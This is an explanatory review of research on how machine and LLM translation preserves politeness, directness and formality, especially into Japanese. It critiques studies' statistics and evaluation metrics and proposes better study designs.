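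The plain prompt didn't reduce the emails' emphasis by this measure either, since it kept roughly the same number of intensifiers. But the count doesn't measure how strong they were. If the model turned "so, so sorry" into the Japanese for "very sorry", the tone would be weaker and the count might not change.

### Directness hardly moved

Tenzer and colleagues expected each fuller prompt to produce more indirect wording. The counts show no such pattern.

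| | Level 1 (most direct) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (least direct) | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Plain prompt | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Audience prompt | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Detailed prompt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

A higher average means less direct wording, so the detailed prompt, which said that Japanese communication is often indirect, produced the most direct translations. This is weak evidence, because the levels are ranks rather than measured distances and each row's average comes from only four to six codes. Changing one phrase in the last row from level 1 to level 5 would raise that row's average from 2.2 to 3.0.

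Tenzer and colleagues warn that the default output of language models is often too direct, casual or impolite. Their counts of first names support the claim that the translations were too casual, at least by the standards of Japanese business etiquette. But the study doesn't establish that they were too direct, because it includes no emails by Japanese employees for comparison. The translations were too direct if those employees usually hint at such requests, but may not have been if they state the request openly and surround it with apologies and humble verbs.

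The email study by Sakai and colleagues did include emails that Japanese employees wrote unaided, but it can't settle this question either, because it counted indirectness and softening together. Researchers would need to code the employees' emails separately on each scale.

### What Japanese readers thought

For the second half of the study, Tenzer and colleagues recruited 50 native Japanese speakers through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Forty-one were women, and the average age was 44. Each person rated all 15 translations, which gave 750 sets of ratings. They read the translations in random order, without the English originals, and never saw two versions of the same email in a row. The researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance.

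Readers rated their agreement with eight statements about the email on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements were about whether its politeness, directness and formality were appropriate and effective for the situation, and five were about how willing the reader would be to comply with it. The researchers averaged the ratings within each set of statements.

| | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Detailed prompt |
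|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

The researchers used an analysis of variance to test whether the three averages differed by more than chance would explain. The averages did differ for appropriateness (*F* = 9.44, *p* < 0.001) and for willingness to comply (*F* = 6.16, *p* = 0.004). The researchers then compared the prompts in pairs, correcting for the three comparisons.

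| Comparison | Gain in appropriateness | *p* | Gain in willingness | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience over plain | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 0.061 |
| Detailed over plain | 0.31 | 0.002 | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| Detailed over audience | 0.11 | 0.330 | 0.10 | 0.429 |

Readers therefore found the emails from both fuller prompts more appropriate than those from the plain one, but only the detailed prompt's emails clearly made them more willing to comply. A second analysis, which accounted for some people giving higher scores overall and some emails receiving them, led to the same conclusions, with *p* = 0.206 for the audience prompt's effect on willingness.

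The journal version of the study, *Prompting for Pragmatics* (2026), describes a threshold effect, in which a little cultural information helps and further instructions add no significant benefit. Its abstract reports that both fuller prompts significantly outperformed the plain one. In the 2025 figures, this holds for appropriateness, but the audience prompt did not significantly improve willingness. The threshold itself is uncertain, because the detailed prompt scored slightly higher than the audience prompt on both measures, and a study of this size could easily miss a real gain of 0.1.

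The spread of the scores doesn't support Tenzer and colleagues' further claim that readers agreed more as the prompts became fuller. For appropriateness, the standard deviations were 0.83, 0.91 and 0.84.

The codes also do not explain the preferences. Readers rated the audience translations above the plain ones, although the audience translations contained fewer downgraders. They may have responded to the surnames, the stronger apologies and thanks, or something that nobody coded. Similarly, *Email requests*, a study of how instructors judged students' emails in English, found that non-native speakers used fewer grammatical softeners than native speakers, yet instructors perceived the non-native speakers as more polite. More softening in a translation therefore does not prove that readers will find it more polite.

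### How good is 5.52 out of 7?

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the plain translations scored well above neutral. Most readers did not seem to find them clearly inappropriate, even though they used first names, which Japanese business etiquette advises against. The detailed prompt raised the score by 0.31, about a fifth of the gap between 5.52 and the top of the scale.

The starting point may have been high because the plain translations were good enough, because readers accepted a first name with *-san* as normal in an international company, or because people who take online surveys tend to agree with statements. An average can hide a minority who took offence, and in a real office the supervisor may belong to that minority.

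A native baseline would help decide between these explanations. Lim, Cosley and Fussell (2022) built one for emails in English in *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication*. They gave students everyday situations, such as asking a boss for a week off to attend a wedding abroad. Native English speakers wrote in English, and native Chinese speakers wrote some emails in English and some in Chinese. Microsoft's Bing Translator then translated the Chinese emails into English. The final set had 30 emails of each of the three kinds, and 225 Americans who spoke only English read six each.

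| | Native English | Chinese speakers' English | Translated from Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.93 | 5.69 | 4.48 |
| Appropriateness | 5.30 | 4.92 | 4.07 |
| Willingness to accept the request | 5.43 | 5.29 | 4.66 |
| Gap between intended and perceived politeness | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.65 |

Even the emails by native speakers scored only 5.30 for appropriateness, which shows that 7 is an unrealistic target and that a score in the fives could be as good as people normally get. But 5.52 isn't necessarily better than native quality, because the studies used different languages, questions and readers.

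The last row compares how polite the writers meant to be with how polite readers found their emails, both rated on the same scales. Tenzer and colleagues did not measure this. On average, readers rated the machine-translated emails 0.59 points less polite than the writers had intended, compared with 0.11 for native emails. For someone checking a translation tool, whether readers understood what the writer intended is close to the most important question.

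The translation system in that study is out of date, and its effect on tone is hard to separate from its effect on clarity. Readers found the translated emails much less clear, and generally rated unclear emails as less appropriate. Current models make fewer errors of meaning, so a new study could better isolate tone.

As with forms of address, human translations are a less dependable baseline than native writing. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, Kayano and Sugawara (2025) compared five English translations of investor texts from 33 listed Japanese companies, including each company's official human translation. Both experts and users preferred the version by a language model given instructions about purpose and audience, and the official translations were marked down for style.

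### Weak points in the design

The Japanese counts rely on one research assistant's coding. She knew the scheme well, but nobody else coded the translations independently, so it is unknown how often a second coder would have chosen a different level of directness. With only four to six directness codes per prompt, a few disagreements could reverse the order of the prompts. She also coded the translations after the English emails, and if she could tell which prompt had produced which text, her expectations may have influenced her codes.

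Having only five emails limits the study more than having only 50 readers. More readers would make the estimate more precise for these emails, but not for others. Suppose the true benefit of the detailed prompt varies between emails with a standard deviation of 0.4. Even with unlimited readers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average benefit would be about ±0.5 points with five emails and ±0.15 with thirty. The observed gain of 0.31 could also come largely from one email. The average would be the same if the refusal improved by 1.55 points and the other four emails did not change.

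The study covers one model and one translation for each combination of email and prompt. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results, which helps when comparing prompts but hides how much the translations would vary in ordinary use. Tenzer and colleagues expected their results to apply to other models, and perhaps more strongly to weaker ones, but that remains uncertain. In *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, Fong and Hayashi gave the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B instructions about formality and culture. The instructions fixed honorifics in one line of a business dialogue but left style problems in others.

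Tenzer and colleagues selected readers for their first language and their record in earlier surveys, without requiring management experience. The median participant finished in 14 minutes, which leaves less than a minute to read each email and respond to eight statements. A manager considering a real request might read more slowly and notice more.

Some statements also fit the emails poorly. "I intend to comply with the content of this email" makes sense for a deadline extension, but a thank-you note contains no request to comply with. Averaging over all five emails may have diluted any effect on those that contained a request.

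The appropriateness score has a more serious problem because it averages readers' answers on directness, politeness and formality. The published averages therefore can't show whether readers objected to the directness. Even the separate answers on directness wouldn't show whether a reader who disagreed that it was appropriate found the email too blunt or too vague.

### A stronger version

A better study would start with at least 30 situations. Most should involve a supervisor, but some should involve a close colleague, so that a system can't score well by making every email formal. For each situation, the researchers would collect an email that a Japanese employee wrote from a description of the situation, without seeing any English. They would add a professional translation, the outputs of several current models, and a version that is deliberately too blunt. If readers give the blunt version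 5.5 as well, the questions are not sensitive enough.

To find out which features affect the ratings, the researchers could make copies of the plain translation of the request, each with one feature changed. One copy might replace the first name with a title and surname, another might add an apology before the request, and a third might turn the want statement into a question. Readers' scores for these edited emails would show how much each feature matters, which a comparison of whole prompts cannot do.

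Two native speakers should code every Japanese text separately, without knowing where it came from, and report Cohen's kappa for each category. Suppose they sort 100 requests into direct and indirect, each calls 70 of them direct, and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. That is too low to support a claim about small shifts in directness. A weighted kappa suits the full five-level scale better because it counts a disagreement between levels 1 and 5 as worse than one between levels 2 and 3.

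At two and a half hours per text, coding 30 situations in five versions would take 375 hours, not counting a second coder's time. The team could reduce this by coding only the main sentence and its supportive moves, or by coding every version for a random third of the situations.

The readers should be people who manage staff in Japanese workplaces. Each reader should see only one randomly chosen version of each situation, as in the study by Lim and colleagues. Seeing three versions of the same email makes small differences easier to detect, but it also draws attention to wording that a busy manager might never notice.

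The researchers should also decide what to tell readers about the sender. When Lim and colleagues revealed that a writer was not a native speaker, readers rated that writer's emails as more appropriate, but their ratings of native speakers' emails did not change significantly. A Japanese manager may forgive an American, but not a Japanese colleague, for using a first name. Telling only half the readers about the sender would show how much a good rating depends on such allowances.

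Finally, native readers should answer on two-ended scales. The directness scale could run from −3 (much too indirect) through 0 (about right) to +3 (much too direct), with separate scales for formality and softening. Lim and colleagues used two-ended scales, including one from indirect to direct, but combined it with others, such as ambiguous to clear, into a single boldness score. Scoring each scale separately would show whether an email was blunt or just easy to understand.

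The results should include the full spread of answers as well as the average, because an average of 0 could mean that everyone found the email about right or that half the managers chose −2 and half chose +2. The translations should be compared with the employees' own emails. If managers rate those emails −0.2 on average and the model's translations +1.1, the translations are too direct for these readers. If both averages are near −0.2, the translations are not too direct, even if the wording looks direct to a coder.

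## Scoring politeness and formality on both sides of a translation

Hand coding takes two and a half hours per email, which is too slow for comparing several systems in a dozen language pairs. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, automated the work with models that predict native speakers' ratings. One model scores the source text, another scores the translation, and a correlation measures how well the scores agree. This makes it practical to test thousands of texts, but the correlation alone cannot show whether a system has a default.

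### From ratings to a score

The method starts with texts that native speakers have rated. For politeness, it uses the dataset from *Comparing Styles across Languages* (Havaldar, Pressimone et al., 2023), which has 5,700 short passages in each of four languages (English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese). The passages come from pages where Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles. Three native speakers rated each passage on a five-point scale from rude to polite, and the researchers averaged their ratings. A second dataset covers formality in Yahoo Answers posts, and a third covers intimacy (how emotionally close the writer and reader seem) in social media posts. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

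The researchers then trained a *style model* for each language and style, 14 in all. Each is a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, tuned to predict the ratings. On this scale, the English passage "This has already been debated to death" scores 0.024 for politeness, and "Oh I believe this was already debated!" scores 0.465. They trained a separate model for each language so that it would learn one culture's norms without interference from the others.

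A translation system then receives each text with a plain instruction to translate it. The style model for the source language, *C*₁, scores the original text *x*, and the one for the target language, *C*₂, scores the translation *T*(*x*). The *style alignment score* is the correlation between the two:

*A* = *r*(*C*₁(*x*), *C*₂(*T*(*x*)))

If *sᵢ* and *tᵢ* are the scores of the *i*th source text and its translation, and *s̄* and *t̄* are the averages, then

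*r* = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*tᵢ* − *t̄*) / √(Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²)

A score of 1 means the translations' scores rise in a straight line with the sources' scores, and 0 means there is no linear relationship between them.

Politeness ratings reflect a text's content as well as its wording. *TyDiP* (2022), an earlier politeness dataset also drawn from Wikipedia discussions, asked raters to give each request a single score based on both its phrasing and its content. A demand that someone stop editing will probably seem less polite than an offer of help, however blandly a system translates them. *A* can therefore be well above zero even if the translations have lost most differences in wording.

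### Results for six systems

Havaldar and colleagues tested six systems, all since replaced or updated. The table shows each system's average *A* over the three styles and all their language pairs.

| System | Average *A* |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.48 |
| NLLB 1.3B | 0.45 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.37 |

GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor, and Google Translate beat both. Newer systems may score higher, but Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, found that ten systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all conveyed meaning better than tone, and tone better than social fit.

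The averages hide large differences between language pairs. These are GPT-4's scores for politeness.

| From | Into English | Into Spanish | Into Japanese | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Spanish | 0.66 | – | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 0.55 | 0.48 | – | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.47 | – |

The lowest correlation, 0.31, is for English into Japanese. The politeness of the English text therefore accounts for only about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in the Japanese scores. Chance is unlikely to explain such a low correlation. If a quarter of the 2,280 test texts were English, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.23 to 0.38. Google Translate scored higher on the same pair, at 0.45.

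### Is the weakness "non-Western"?

Havaldar and colleagues conclude that systems perform worst when translating into what they call non-Western languages (Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese). GPT-4's averages for each target language only partly support this. A dash means the dataset did not include the language.

| Into | Politeness | Intimacy | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
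| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.62 | – |
| Italian | – | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| French | – | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | – | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.28 | – |
| Japanese | 0.39 | – | – |

Portuguese is a Romance language closely related to Spanish, and whether Brazil counts as Western depends on the definition. The scores also don't split between Western and non-Western languages. GPT-4 scored badly on intimacy in Portuguese, but it scored higher on formality in Portuguese than in English or French. Google Translate's average formality score was higher for translations into Portuguese than into any of the other three languages. French, which is Western by any definition, scored far below Spanish on intimacy, and Chinese matched Spanish on politeness. The clearest weaknesses are politeness in Japanese and intimacy in Chinese and Portuguese.

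Measurement error may explain part of the Portuguese problem. The Portuguese intimacy model had a typical error of 0.244, the largest of the six models, compared with 0.127 for English. A less accurate style model lowers the correlation even if the translations are good. This cannot explain the low Chinese score, because the Chinese and Spanish intimacy models had the same error, 0.156.

### Why a correlation misses a default

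Suppose three English messages have politeness scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and three systems translate them. The first system makes every message a little ruder, the second moves the scores toward the middle, and the third changes the messages' politeness ranking.

| System | Translation scores | *r* | Change in average | Spread compared with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruder throughout | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 1 | −0.1 | 1 |
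| Flattened | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mixed up | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The source scores differ from their average by −0.3, 0 and +0.3, and the flattened translations differ from theirs by −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The top of the formula for *r* is 0.03 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.06. The bottom is √(0.18 × 0.02), which is also 0.06, so *r* is 1. The ruder translations also have an *r* of 1, because subtracting 0.1 from every score lowers their average by 0.1 too, so the differences from the average stay the same.

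This matters because the three descriptions of models' defaults predict changes that a correlation doesn't measure. English habits would lower the average formality of translations into a language whose speakers expect more of it, and a formal written register would raise the average. A pull toward neutral would reduce the spread of formality scores. In principle, a system could have any of these defaults and still get a correlation of 1.

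In practice, flattening often does lower *A*, because it makes the real differences between translations smaller than the random errors in scoring them. Suppose a style model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the translations' true politeness has a standard deviation of 0.20 and tracks the source perfectly, *A* can reach 0.20/√(0.20² + 0.10²), or 0.89. If the system reduces that spread to 0.07, the limit falls to 0.57. A low *A* could therefore come from flattened translations, mixed-up ones or an inaccurate style model.

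An audit should report three measures separately:

- *Level* is the average score of the translations minus that of the sources, *t̄* − *s̄*. It shows whether the system makes texts more or less polite overall.
- *Spread* is the standard deviation of the translations' scores divided by that of the sources, *σₜ*/*σₛ*. A value below 1 means that differences in tone have shrunk.
- *Ranking* is Spearman's ρ, equal to 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)) when there are no ties, where *dᵢ* is the difference between a text's rank among the sources and its translation's rank. It shows whether the politest sources became the politest translations.

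*A* is close to the ranking measure, but it also falls when the scores are in the right order but unevenly spaced. Translations that scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.9 in the example would have a ρ of 1 and an *r* of 0.91.

Together, level, spread and *r* account for the whole average squared difference between the scores of the sources and their translations:

mean of (*tᵢ* − *sᵢ*)² = (*t̄* − *s̄*)² + (*σₜ* − *σₛ*)² + 2*σₜσₛ*(1 − *r*)

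The ruder system's total of 0.01 comes entirely from the first term. The flattened system's total of 0.027 comes from the second, and the mixed-up system's 0.18 comes from the third.

### Do translations drift toward neutral?

Havaldar and colleagues examined the spread of scores in one case, the politeness of translations from English. The translations clustered in the middle of the scale, between 0.4 and 0.6, and rarely scored in the top or bottom tenth, although texts by native writers sometimes did. The translations' scores also had smaller standard deviations.

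| | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts by native writers | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Translations from English | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

More than half of the variation appeared to be lost in Japanese. The English passages do not explain the loss, since their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.22.

In one example, GPT-4 translated an irritated Japanese editor's reply into fairly neutral English, raising its politeness score from 0.25 to 0.57. In another, it translated an informal Portuguese warning about a married man as "Don't be under the illusion that he is going to leave", and the formality score rose from 0 to 1. The second example fits a shift toward formal language better than a pull toward neutral. The researchers chose examples with large differences, so these two do not show how common either error is.

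The smaller spread may also come partly from the style models. Their developers trained them to minimise squared error, which rewards a model for guessing near the average when it is unsure. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive the effect for linear regression. If texts have a true rating of *y* and the average rating is *μ*, the model's average prediction for them is

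*μ* + *R*²(*y* − *μ*)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in ratings that the model explains. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) describes the same tendency in many other kinds of machine-learning model.

For Japanese politeness, the ratings had a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.205, and the style model's typical error was 0.160. This gives an *R*² of about 1 − (0.160/0.205)², or 0.39. If all three raters called a passage polite, giving it a true score of 1, the model would score it about 0.58 + 0.39 × 0.42 = 0.74 on average. The model would give few texts a score near 1, even texts written by Japanese people.

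This would not bias the comparison much if style models had scored both the native texts and the translations, but the native figures appear to be human ratings. The 2023 study by Havaldar and colleagues reports standard deviations of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.80 for Spanish, Japanese and Chinese on a scale from −2 to 2. Divided by four to fit the 0 to 1 scale, these become 0.23, 0.205 and 0.20, which match the native figures. Nobody had rated the translations by hand, so their scores must have come from the style models. Ratings by three people also contain random disagreement, which widens their spread and which no model should reproduce.

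The published errors allow a rough correction. If a model's predictions are as accurate as its information allows, the standard deviation of those predictions is √(SD² − RMSE²), where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the model's typical error. The third row below applies this formula to the native texts.

| | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
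| Native texts, human ratings | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Style model's typical error | 0.164 | 0.160 | 0.147 |
| Native texts, expected model scores | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Translations in the main comparison | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4's translations | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the main comparison, the correction removes the narrowing in Spanish and nearly all of it in Chinese, but the Japanese translations still have about 30 per cent less spread than expected. The paper doesn't name the translation system used in this comparison. After correction, GPT-4's translations have 15 to 26 per cent less spread than expected in the three languages, rather than the 39 to 50 per cent suggested by the uncorrected figures.

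GPT-4 therefore does seem to narrow the spread of style scores somewhat. When Havaldar and colleagues applied RASTA, their correction method, the same style models gave GPT-4's translations spreads of 0.18, 0.13 and 0.15, so the models can detect more variety than they did in its plain translations.

However, the estimate assumes that the style models work as well on translations as on native texts, although they were trained only on native texts. The researchers also compared the texts using an embedding model, which represents each text as a point and places similar texts close together. Polite translations were on average 2.66 units from polite native texts in the same language, farther than polite native texts were from rude ones (2.01). If the style models are less certain about such unfamiliar text, they may score it even closer to the average.

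### A check that would settle it

The easiest check is to run the style models on native texts that were not in their training data. This would replace the estimates of 0.16, 0.13 and 0.14 with measured values, and it needs no new ratings.

A full answer requires human ratings. Native speakers could rate 200 translations and 200 native texts in random order, without knowing which are which. With samples of that size, the standard error of each standard deviation is about 5 per cent of that standard deviation, so a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 would be clear. Each text should have the same number of raters, because averages over fewer people vary more. If the ratings vary as much for the translations as for the native texts, the apparent neutrality came from the style models. If they vary less for the translations, the translations really are more uniform.

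The same ratings would show whether the models treat translations differently from native texts. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025), a study of poverty estimates from satellite images, measures this kind of shrinkage by fitting a line to a model's predictions against the true values in held-out data. A slope of 0.4 means that a difference of 1 in the true values becomes a difference of 0.4 in the predictions. A tester could fit separate lines for native texts and translations. A lower slope for translations would mean the style model understates differences among translations more than differences among native texts. Havaldar and colleagues say a further study with native raters would have strengthened their work, but they lacked the resources.

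Where the scores cluster is also a clue to whether the style model or the translation system caused the clustering. A style model pulls uncertain scores toward the average of its training ratings, which is 0.58 for Japanese, while a system that neutralises its translations should pull scores toward 0.5. This doesn't help with Spanish, because its ratings average 0.51.

### Evidence that does not use a style model

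In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) measured emotion using lists of words that people associate with feelings such as joy or fear. They took the 20 most emotionally intense sentences from a professional Italian translation of part of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* and checked whether translations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model had similar intensity. Each model matched the professional translation in only five or six of the 20. The paper's percentages, 38 to 46 per cent, do not agree with these counts, but both are below half.

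Choosing the most intense sentences in one translation almost guarantees that other translations will be less intense at those points, so the apparent flattening may come from the selection. Even after professional translators revised the models' output, it matched only four to eight of the 20. A fairer test would choose the sentences by their intensity in the English original.

A larger experiment in the same paper had the opposite result. Two small systems translated a million tokens of Italian science fiction into English, and both used more emotional words than the source. Emotion also differs from politeness, since an angry message can use *Sie* throughout.

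The evidence that translation loses style is clearer for speech. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) examined whether systems keep features of natural speech such as hesitations and restarts. In all eight languages, a model judge scored nearly every system higher for preserving meaning than for preserving style. Removing an "um" can make a speaker sound more certain, but this doesn't show that the systems also make a rude speaker sound more polite.

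### Does 0.6 in English mean 0.6 in Japanese?

Havaldar and colleagues define an ideal translation as one that gets the same score in the target language as the source text got in its own. This makes sense because Japanese raters judge Japanese texts by their own norms. A score of 0.5 should therefore mean that Japanese readers find a text neutral, just as 0.5 in English means that English speakers do.

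The separate models also capture differences in how polite similar wording seems in each language, which applying English rules to all of them would miss. In the 2023 study by Havaldar and colleagues, American raters labelled the question "are we sure that he was born in Milton, West Dunbartonshire?" neutral. Chinese raters labelled a similar question, about whether an article needed so many pictures, slightly rude. The word for "please" was a strong sign of politeness in Japanese but not in English, Spanish or Chinese.

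But raters in different countries may not use the scale the same way. The 2023 study deliberately did not centre each rater's scores, and the averages on the 0 to 1 scale were 0.51 in English and Spanish, 0.58 in Japanese and 0.47 in Chinese. Japanese editors may write more politely, or Japanese raters may give higher scores for the same degree of politeness.

The two explanations lead to different verdicts on the same translation. Suppose an English passage with an average score of 0.51 is translated into a Japanese one that also scores 0.51. If Japanese raters are more generous, the translation is less polite than the source, because an equally polite Japanese passage would score 0.58. If Japanese editors are more polite, the equal scores may be accurate, but the translation will still seem less polite than most of what those editors write. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, about 64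 per cent of the native Japanese passages would score higher.

A correlation avoids this problem for the same reason that it misses a default. If Japanese raters added 0.07 to every score, *A* would not change, but the level measure would be wrong by 0.07. If they avoided the ends of the scale, the spread measure would be wrong as well. It is therefore safer to calculate level and spread from texts that native speakers wrote in the target language for similar situations. If *y* stands for those texts, the formulas become

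level = mean *C*₂(*T*(*x*)) − mean *C*₂(*y*)

spread = SD *C*₂(*T*(*x*)) / SD *C*₂(*y*)

One style model now scores everything, so differences between countries in how people use the scale cancel out. Much of the models' tendency to give scores near the average also cancels out, unless it is stronger for translations. When ranking, we still have to compare each translation with its source.

The native texts must match the sources in purpose and audience. If the English sources are complaints and the Japanese texts are thank-you notes, the level measure will show a politeness gap that the translation system did not cause. The style models need to suit the situation too. Wikipedia discussions include editors disagreeing with strangers, but few or no employees asking a supervisor for more time, so a tester should check the scores that a model trained on these discussions gives such emails against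 native readers' ratings before relying on them.

Even a well-matched score is an average of ratings from readers who disagree. In the 2023 study, agreement between the three raters averaged only 0.186 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters). Where a mistake would be serious, the tester should therefore look at the separate ratings too.

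## Why standard quality scores miss these errors, and what checklists catch

Google Translate put an Indonesian subtitle line, roughly "Zhiya, we can't change what happened in the past", into Korean as "Zhiya, 과거에 일어난 일은 우리가 바꿀 수 없습니다" (*gwageo-e ireonan ireun uriga bakkul su eopseumnida*). The Korean keeps the meaning, and CometKiwi, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, scored it 0.895, in the top quarter. Haznitrama and Oh also had a model judge check the translation against 23 yes-or-no questions about meaning, intent and social fit, and it passed only 2. The line needed a warm tone, and the translation was too cold, perhaps partly because its *-seumnida* ending belongs to the formal *hapsyo* level.

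### What the standard scores measure

CometKiwi builds on a score introduced by *COMET* (2020). The earlier score's neural network turns the source text, the translation and a human reference translation into vectors, compares the translation's vector with the other two, and predicts the rating a person would give. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) adapted the method in *CometKiwi* to work without a reference. They trained their network first on 657,000 human ratings from yearly news translation contests, then on further ratings and on translations in which annotators had marked individual errors.

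*Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023) presents GEMBA, a simpler method that prompts a GPT model to score a translation from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 0 as "no meaning preserved" and 100 as "perfect meaning and grammar". When given a reference translation, GPT-4 ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as professional annotators 89.8 per cent of the time.

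These scores do their intended job well, but none of them uses a description of who is writing to whom, and a sentence with *du* can preserve the meaning as well as one with *Sie*. CometKiwi's early training on news may add to the problem, because a formal translation of news is usually right. GEMBA's scores are also coarse. Without a reference translation, GPT-4 gave about 60 per cent of all translations exactly 95, which leaves little room to show a difference in tone.

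### Rating fit separately from meaning

Merx and colleagues gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for preserved meaning and one for *adaptedness*, which is how well the translation suits the audience and purpose in its brief. To test whether the two differ, they had five native speakers, one each for French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, rate 160 translations each.

The ratings for meaning and adaptedness correlated at 0.86, as one would expect, since a garbled translation is unfit for any purpose. But they differed by more than 20 points for 12 per cent of the translations, and for 21.4 per cent of those from conversations. The Khmer annotator gave one translation 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

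A translation can suit the situation better but follow the source less closely. For example, Gemma 3 27B translated "I am glad that you agree" into French with and without a brief describing a sarcastic message between two female friends. Without the brief, it wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which stays close to the English but uses *vous*. With the brief, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. A friend might well write that, but nothing in the English corresponds to *finalement*.

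For the full study, Gemini 3 Flash served as the judge and gave both ratings. It was given the source, the brief and the translation, but not told whether the translator had received the brief. The table shows how closely its ratings and the scores from XCOMET-XL, a newer relative of COMET, tracked the native speakers' ratings.

| Correlation with the native speaker | Judge, meaning | Judge, adaptedness | XCOMET-XL, meaning |
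|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The judge was less reliable on adaptedness than on meaning in every language. With 160 translations, the 95 per cent interval for the Khmer figure of 0.54 runs from about 0.41 to 0.64, so the gap between Khmer and French is not due to sampling error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, agreed with people slightly less on adaptedness than Flash did. Because each language had one annotator, nobody knows how closely two Khmer speakers would have agreed.

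### When tone improves and the score does not

Three studies have compared standard quality scores with a measure of tone or fit. Havaldar and colleagues correlated their style alignment score with GEMBA and CometKiwi.

| | Style and GEMBA | Style and CometKiwi | GEMBA and CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | −0.15 | −0.55 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.65 |
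| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| NLLB 1.3B | 0.03 | −0.27 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.37 | −0.18 | 0.29 |

The two standard scores largely agree with each other but not with style alignment. Style alignment is a single figure for each language pair and style, so these correlations presumably compare language pairs, which differ in many ways besides tone. They therefore don't show that CometKiwi scores translations lower for being polite.

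A better test keeps the texts and languages the same and changes only the tone. Havaldar and colleagues provide one by having GPT-4 retranslate the same texts with RASTA. For politeness in Japanese, style alignment rose from 0.39 to 0.70. The standard quality scores barely changed, with GEMBA moving from 94.7 to 94.8 and CometKiwi from 0.80 to 0.78.

Merx and colleagues found that a standard score can fall when adaptedness rises. When Gemma 3 27B received a brief, its adaptedness rose in all five languages, but its XCOMET-XL score dropped by 0.014 to 0.049. ChrF++, which counts the characters and words a translation shares with the reference, dropped by 3.7 to 11.1 points. In 21 to 50 per cent of conversation and social media cases, the judge preferred the translation made with the brief but XCOMET-XL scored the other higher. This happened in roughly 10 per cent of cases for more formal text,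 such as how-to guides. The drop in XCOMET-XL was much smaller for Qwen 3.5 27B, at 0.003 in Indonesian, the only language in that test.

The formal reference translations in the test set explain some of this. Some of it may also reflect real errors, as *finalement* suggests. When the judge had the brief, it rated the adapted translations higher for meaning than the plain ones, by 2.4 points in French and 1.2 in Khmer. When Merx and colleagues had it rate meaning again without the brief, it rated the adapted translations lower, by 2.3 points in French and 3.4 in Khmer. Either the judge counted justified changes as errors, or adapting the tone made the translations slightly less accurate. We don't know which, because no native speaker rated the translations without the brief.

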